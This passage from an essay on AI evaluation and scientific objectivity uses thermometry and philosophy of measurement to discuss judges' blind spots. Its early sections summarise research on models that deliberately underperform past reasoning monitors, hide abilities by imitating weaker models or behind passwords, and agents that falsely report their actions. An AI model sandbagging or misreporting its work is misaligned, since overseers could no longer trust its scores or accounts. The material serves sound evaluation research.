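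A second source is especially useful when the model might mislead the evaluator. Mahran proves that a model controlling one source can hide only the distinctions that every other source misses. For example, if an agent reports that it changed no files but a log it can't alter records a deletion, the contradiction exposes the false report. If the log records only commands, the agent can still lie about why it deleted the file. The proof assumes that the evaluator compares the sources and that the model's deception doesn't affect the other sources. An internal probe meets the second condition only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads.

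Comparing two sources can help even when the model writes both. Mahran describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2% to 6% of successful attempts when the models did not know about it and 16% to 36% when they did, so even then it caught most of them.

### Known and unknown blind spots

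All these remedies work well against a blind spot that someone has identified. For example, a developer who knows that her judge ignores reasoning can remove that particular limit by adding a judge that evaluates reasoning and testing the fix on pairs of solutions that differ only in their reasoning.

Evaluators can also discover blind spots they did not suspect. Luo and colleagues mapped models and questions by which models answered which questions correctly. The 250 questions of one navigation task formed two clusters, and the researchers found only afterwards that one held the 145 questions with the answer "No" and the other the 105 with "Yes". They then estimated how much each model's score owed to such answer categories, which total scores don't show. Two models had totals only 14 correct answers apart, but removing this contribution moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions.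 Ranks shift easily among 1,348 models, and questions with different answers may also differ in content, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. The map could show this pattern only because the models' marks already differed between the two groups of questions. Where the marks don't differ, someone has to examine the answers another way. Repeated searches by different methods make a serious blind spot less likely, but they can't show that none remains, because whoever checks the last evaluator faces the same problem.

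### Where extra effort should help

Mahran derives a testable prediction about a capable model that hides an ability by imitating a weaker one. Extra effort on the capable model, such as better prompts or more time, should not make the imitation easier to detect. Improving the evaluator can, once it can tell the two models' replies apart on at least one of its questions. If the imitation is exact, neither will help.

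The prediction applies only if the extra effort on the examinee leaves the concealment in place. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers recovered hidden abilities by working on the examinee. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and often restored the hidden ability by training the models further on a few good examples. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models that were underperforming on purpose, and some of their scores rose. These methods broke the concealment, so they don't contradict the prediction, but they show that a developer who suspects concealment should not spend all her effort on the evaluator.

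Mahran presents the prediction as untested. A direct test would vary the effort of the evaluator and the imitator separately and measure how often the evaluator distinguishes the imitator from the model it imitates. It would also need to include weak models that aren't concealing any ability, because a detector that treats every failure as concealment could catch many clumsy imitators and look successful while wrongly flagging every model that can't do the task.

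## What dependence on the instrument implies for objectivity

An evaluator who replaces a coarse judge with a sharper one still gets a result that depends on the judge. Whether this makes the result less objective depends on what "objective" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes several meanings and treats objectivity as a matter of degree. Four meanings matter for AI evaluation: truth about the model, agreement between observers, invariance when the instrument changes, and freedom from personal choice.

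### Four senses of "objective"

In the strictest sense, a claim is objective if it correctly describes a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature is the same for both. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called a description free of every point of view "the view from nowhere".

People also call a result objective when different observers accept it. Someone from northern England and someone from Mexico may disagree about whether yesterday was hot, but both will accept that it was 21°C. A result is objective in the sense of invariance if it stays the same when the instrument changes, for example when an alcohol thermometer replaces a mercury one.

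Finally, a procedure can be objective because it leaves no room for personal choice. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this mechanical objectivity. The Nixon administration wanted something similar when it tied social security payments to a price index, so that increases no longer depended on political bargaining. But the formula removed choice only from the yearly decision. The index's designers had already made choices, such as assuming that consumers are better off with whatever they prefer. The historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt such procedures mainly when others don't trust their judgement. Such distrust is a good reason for developers to use fixed scoring rules on their own models, even when an expert might grade more accurately.

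Cedar's score of 84 on the multiplication test is objective in only some of these senses. The same is true of the probe that predicts whether a product has at least five digits, if it is always right only because it detects the length of the question.

| Sense | Cedar's score of 84 | The probe's perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | True as a count of matches, false as a measure of multiplication | True that the activations differ, no evidence that Cedar is working out the product |
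| Agreement | Everyone who runs the program gets 84 | Everyone who uses the same probe and questions gets the same accuracy |
| Invariance | Rises to 100 if the program accepts commas | Falls to guessing if all the questions have the same length |
| No personal choice | None in the scoring, but someone chose the key's notation | None in the reading, but the researcher chose the property, the layer and the questions |

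People can agree on a result that is false, as they do for Cedar. The nine judges in Kohli's study were also unanimous on 29 items that they got wrong. Nor does truth require agreement, since a mathematician who finds a real flaw in a proof is right even if four colleagues miss it. Invariance doesn't guarantee truth either. If five developers each wrote a matching program and all of them left commas out of the key, Cedar would score 84 every time. A program that assigned scores with a fixed random seed would leave nothing to personal choice, but its scores would be worthless.

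A result that depends on the instrument is, by definition, not invariant. This dependence undermines the truth of a claim only if the claim goes beyond what the instrument can support. "Cedar matched the key 84 times under exact matching" remains true whatever results other programs give, because it specifies the instrument, but it is much less useful than a claim about how well Cedar multiplies.

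### Who certifies the evaluator?

A developer who doubts her answer-only judge can check it against an evaluator that also reads the reasoning. But that evaluator has its own partition, which groups together cases it cannot tell apart. Mahran argues that certifying this evaluator would take a sharper one, which would face the same problem.

This regress need not be infinite. A finite set of inputs has a finest partition, which separates all of them, and a chain of ever sharper evaluators must reach it. In Mahran's example of twenty worked solutions, such a chain can have at most twenty levels. But no evaluator can establish that it has reached the finest partition, so Mahran calls the regress ungrounded.

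An agent can sometimes learn that another agent can tell apart things that it can't. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball in one hand and a green ball in the other, and they look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so if his friend does this, the man can be confident that his friend sees a difference. But he can't check whether the ball his friend calls red is really the red one. Mahran similarly argues that a supervised party may learn that its supervisor draws a further distinction, but not that the supervisor's answers on such cases are correct.

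Mahran concludes that an evaluation compares one agent with another, never with the truth, because any standard would itself be a partition held by some agent. In 2012, he took uncertainty about perception to support a sceptical view of the world, and extended that uncertainty to everything that depends on perception. His 2026 preprint explicitly rejects scepticism about whether facts obtain. According to the preprint, a worked solution is valid or flawed regardless of what any judge can see, but agents have to establish which it is, and nobody has certified the resolution of those agents.

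Without this denial, the argument would imply that a wrong answer merely disagrees with the evaluator. A standard can be correct even if an agent holds it. If Birch answers 16,848 to 321 × 54, for example, it is wrong about arithmetic, and anyone can confirm this by dividing.

The regress is also less of a problem for distinctions that someone can name. A developer who plants an error in a sound solution has a record of which copy is flawed, so she can use the two copies to test a judge that reads mathematics better than she does. In Mahran's terms, her record is part of the evaluator and makes it sharp enough for that pair. The regress remains a problem for distinctions that nobody has thought to test.

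Physicists met a similar difficulty trying to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. They needed a working detector to get a correct result, but they could tell whether the detector worked only by knowing whether its results were correct. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that the facts alone did not break the circle, and that careers and the interests of the scientific community helped to break it. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can settle such disputes by reasoned judgement, using calibration, checks for known sources of error and well-tested theory about the apparatus. Collins answered that "reasonableness" is itself a social category.

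The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Franklin has not shown that such judgement yields results reflecting the facts alone. This is a fair criticism if objectivity requires the view from nowhere, but evaluators need much less than that. Planted errors give them a reason to trust one judge over another, even though someone had to decide which errors to plant.

### Thermometers without a prior standard

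The history of the thermometer is the best reply to the regress. A simple thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid or gas, so its maker has to assume how length depends on temperature:

length = f(temperature)

To test f, the maker would need another thermometer already known to be correct. Early makers could assume that f was a straight line between the freezing and boiling points of water, but this can't be true of every substance. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) gives a comparison in which a mercury thermometer reads 50°C while an alcohol one reads 44°C and a water one 26°C.

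In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a test that required no assumption about f. If a type of thermometer is reliable, different thermometers of that type must at least agree. He found that air thermometers agreed best. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an essay on Chang's work, describes this comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Regnault still had to assume that a body has only one temperature at a time. His test could not give final proof, since someone could always vary another feature of the instruments. He also needed trained judgement to decide when the agreement was good enough.

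Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from beliefs they have not proved, use them to build instruments, and then use the instruments to correct the beliefs. Thermometers came to correct the sense of touch in this way. At each stage, scientists needed only reasons to prefer one imperfect thermometer to another.

In *Calibration*, the philosopher of measurement Eran Tal (2017) describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between an instrument's final states, or indications, and features of the objects it measures. An indication, such as a number on a display, is a fact about the instrument, while a measurement outcome is a claim about the object, usually with an uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%.

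To get from an instrument's readings to a measurement result, scientists model the whole process, including the object, the instrument and the surroundings. For example, a measuring rod expands when it warms up, so they correct its readings for temperature. Nobody knows the true value to compare the results with, so scientists judge the model partly by whether its assumptions fit together and whether the corrected results are consistent.

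For the multiplication test, the indication is Cedar's 84 matches. The developer's model of the process includes her key's lack of commas. If that explains all the missing marks, every rejected answer should contain a comma and match the key once she removes it. All sixteen do, so she can correct the outcome to 100 right answers out of 100 without consulting a perfect instrument. If the questions are a random sample, she can add the usual margin for a perfect score on 100 questions, about 3 points.

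### How far the analogy carries

Regnault's test is easy to apply to benchmarks. An evaluator can write several versions of a benchmark and check whether each model scores the same on all of them. But models are sensitive to superficial rewording, as Jo and Wilson point out, so a small gap between two models on one version may disappear on another.

Comparability is also too weak on its own. Ten copies of the comma-rejecting program agree perfectly, while ten language model judges might disagree about a few answers. Regnault's test would favour the program, even if the judges assessed Cedar more accurately. In thermometry too, the test could at best identify a reliable thermometer, which might not be the one that best tracked real temperature.

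Thermometer makers could eventually draw on a theory of heat, but theories of ability are much less settled. Evaluators have taken most of them from the study of people, whose errors Jo and Wilson consider more random than those of language models. These theories can transfer poorly. Response time, for example, can reveal fluency or effort in people, but in a language model it may depend mostly on the hardware and the number of other users. Jo and Wilson suggest that the number of reasoning tokens might be informative instead, but that number partly reflects how the developer has set up the system.

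Even the simplest theory needs an assumption that the scores can't confirm. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time in its published wording. Its true score might be 70%, with no effect from the wording, or 80%, with wording that lowers it by 10 points. Jo and Wilson separate the two cases by assuming that wording effects average to zero over all the natural ways to ask the question, an assumption that has the same role as the straight line in early thermometry. But nobody knows the full range of natural wordings or how common each one is, and most benchmarks use only one.

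A theory also has to specify how skills combine. For the question 3 + 4 − 1, an evaluator might treat addition and subtraction as separate skills. If a model needs both to answer, a correct answer is evidence that it has both. If either skill is enough, because there is more than one way to reach the answer, a correct answer is only evidence that the model has at least one. The choice between these assumptions is easy in arithmetic, but researchers may reasonably disagree about it for social reasoning or planning.

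The models being measured are also less stable. Measuring water's boiling point repeatedly does not change it, but developers can train models on published questions, and some models have memorised benchmark solutions. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by keeping a few models with fixed weights as reference points. If a reference model's score changes by more than noise under the same settings, the change came from the test or the judge.

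Theory and instruments can also stop correcting each other. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that the theoretical commitments in benchmark design determine what researchers can recognise as progress. If a field counts only improvements on its existing tests, researchers may never see the evidence that would correct a poor theory of reasoning. The paper proposes Epistematics, a procedure for deriving a test's criteria from what the claimed capability implies. The procedure requires a claim about the mechanism behind the behaviour, which limits its use for abilities such as general reasoning, where researchers have not agreed on the mechanism. It also produces only candidate criteria, which researchers still have to check by experiment.

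Chang's history therefore gives more support to the method than to confidence in present scores. Thermometry also began without a mature theory, so the lack of one doesn't prevent progress in AI evaluation. But evaluators can't yet assume that "reasoning ability" has a single value for each model, as Regnault assumed for the temperature of a body.

### What a capability might be

People can agree on every score and still disagree about what "Cedar can multiply" means. Realists, instrumentalists and operationalists give different answers.

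| Reading | What "Cedar can multiply" means | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Cedar has a property that causes right answers on many tests | Separate tests converge after correction, and disabling one mechanism lowers the scores on all of them |
| Instrumentalist | The description helps people predict what Cedar will do | Predictions succeed, but no common mechanism appears, or rival theories predict equally well |
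| Operationalist | Cedar passed a particular test under particular conditions | Scores change from test to test, and no correction brings them together |

The physicist Percy Bridgman's early work introduced operationalism, the view that the operations used to measure a concept define it. On this view, the two scoring programs measure different abilities, so their scores of 84 and 100 don't conflict. This encourages precise labels, but it makes every measuring operation automatically reliable, so the developer could no longer say that rejecting commas was a mistake in a test of multiplication. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that operationalism creates new concepts without limit. Bridgman later stopped presenting it as a complete theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

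The physicist Ernst Mach held the more moderate view that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly with temperature until people choose one as the standard. Someone could similarly argue that there is no fact about whether 62.7% or 99.9% is GPT-6 Astra's true score on ARC-AGI-3 until people choose a standard harness. This is plausible as a claim about what counts as the "true score", but how well Astra plays with each harness doesn't depend on which one people choose as the standard.

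Realists hold that measurement estimates a property that exists independently of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments for this view. Realism makes sense of measurement error, the distance between a measured value and the real one. It also explains why newer methods tend to improve on older ones and why different methods often give similar results. Evidence of a mechanism would help the realist most. For example, if switching off one small set of Cedar's neurons ruined multiplication in digits, words and invoices but left addition alone, the ability would look much more like a real property of the model.

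A realist can't avoid the need for such evidence by identifying the capability with the behaviour itself, because doing so gives up the causal claim. As Freiesleben points out, success on one task doesn't generally cause success on another. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that people should stop attributing capabilities to language models until someone shows that the capabilities exist. He argues that talk of capabilities is useful if it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, which is close to instrumentalism.

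No experiment will force an instrumentalist to become a realist, because an instrumentalist can treat any evidence of a mechanism as a source of better predictions. But a realist can better explain why correcting a fault in one test should make its results agree with those of a test someone else built. The best interpretation may also depend on the capability. Realism is plausible for multiplication, where separate tests have a clear common target. For general reasoning, several sets of factors can fit the same scores, so the evidence supports no more than instrumentalism.

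### When independent methods agree

The realist's argument from agreement has a good historical example in Chang's account of a dispute about furnaces too hot for ordinary thermometers. The potter Josiah Wedgwood judged their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his temperatures were much higher than those from other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. The rival methods were favoured mostly because they agreed with one another.

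Methods that respond to the same fact should agree, but that fact may not be the one researchers mean to measure. For example, a probe and a written test might both respond to the length of the question.

A simple calculation shows how much this objection matters. Suppose there is a chance c that a shared fault makes every method credit a model with an ability it lacks. Otherwise, each method does so independently with chance f. The chance that n methods all wrongly credit the model is

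c + (1 − c)fⁿ

If the methods always detect the ability in a model that has it, their agreement multiplies the odds that the model has it by one divided by this number. The table uses f = 0.2.

| Methods that agree | No shared fault | 1% chance of a shared fault | 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 125 | 56 | 17 |
| 10 | about 10 million | 100 | 20 |

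Agreement among methods can't multiply the odds that a finding is true by more than 1/c, where c is the chance that the methods share a fault. If c is 5%, adding seven methods raises the factor only from 17 to 20, while reducing c to 1% raises it from 17 to 56 without any new methods. Once a few methods agree, evaluators therefore learn more by looking for shared faults than by adding methods.

One way to look for a shared fault is to apply all the methods to a decoy that is known to lack the ability. For the five-digit question, this could be a small network trained to answer from the length of the question alone. If both the written test and the probe indicate that the decoy has the ability, then neither distinguishes the ability from this shortcut. Decoys can expose only faults that someone has thought of, so c never falls to zero. But agreement between methods that have correctly rejected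 several good decoys is much better evidence than agreement between untested ones.

### Relative to an instrument, but not arbitrary

Suppose someone measures a 119.7 cm shelf with a ruler marked only in centimetres and reports 120 cm. Any length from 119.5 to 120.5 cm would give the same reading, so the reading depends on the ruler's resolution. It also depends on a chosen unit, as does the Eiffel Tower's height of 324 metres. But nobody who uses the ruler properly will get 130 cm. A ruler marked in millimetres gives 1,197 mm, which is consistent with the first reading because it rounds to 120 cm.

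Whether the coarser ruler is good enough depends on the question. It can show that the shelf will fit into an alcove 125 cm wide, but not whether it will fit into one exactly 120 cm wide.

An instrument can also be consistently wrong. If the first centimetre of the ruler has broken off and the user forgets this, the shelf measures 121 cm. The error is the same for everyone, and anyone who knows about the break can subtract it. Cedar's missing marks are similar, but the developer needs the individual answers to correct them, because Birch also scored 84 and its total needs no correction.

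Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 can both be correct, just as a spring has one length with a weight on it and another without. Each score measures performance under stated conditions, and no rounding or subtraction converts one into the other. Someone who knows the conditions can decide which score is relevant.

A result becomes arbitrary when someone chooses the instrument for the number it gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how researchers bias their results by dropping outliers or reporting only the analyses that reach statistical significance. Evaluators can do the same with harnesses. Suppose a developer tries ten equally suitable harnesses, and her model's scores across them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 3 points above the average. If she reports only that score, she gains an advantage unrelated to the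 model, even if every run was accurate. A competitor who picked one harness in advance gets no such advantage, although his score depends on the harness just as much.
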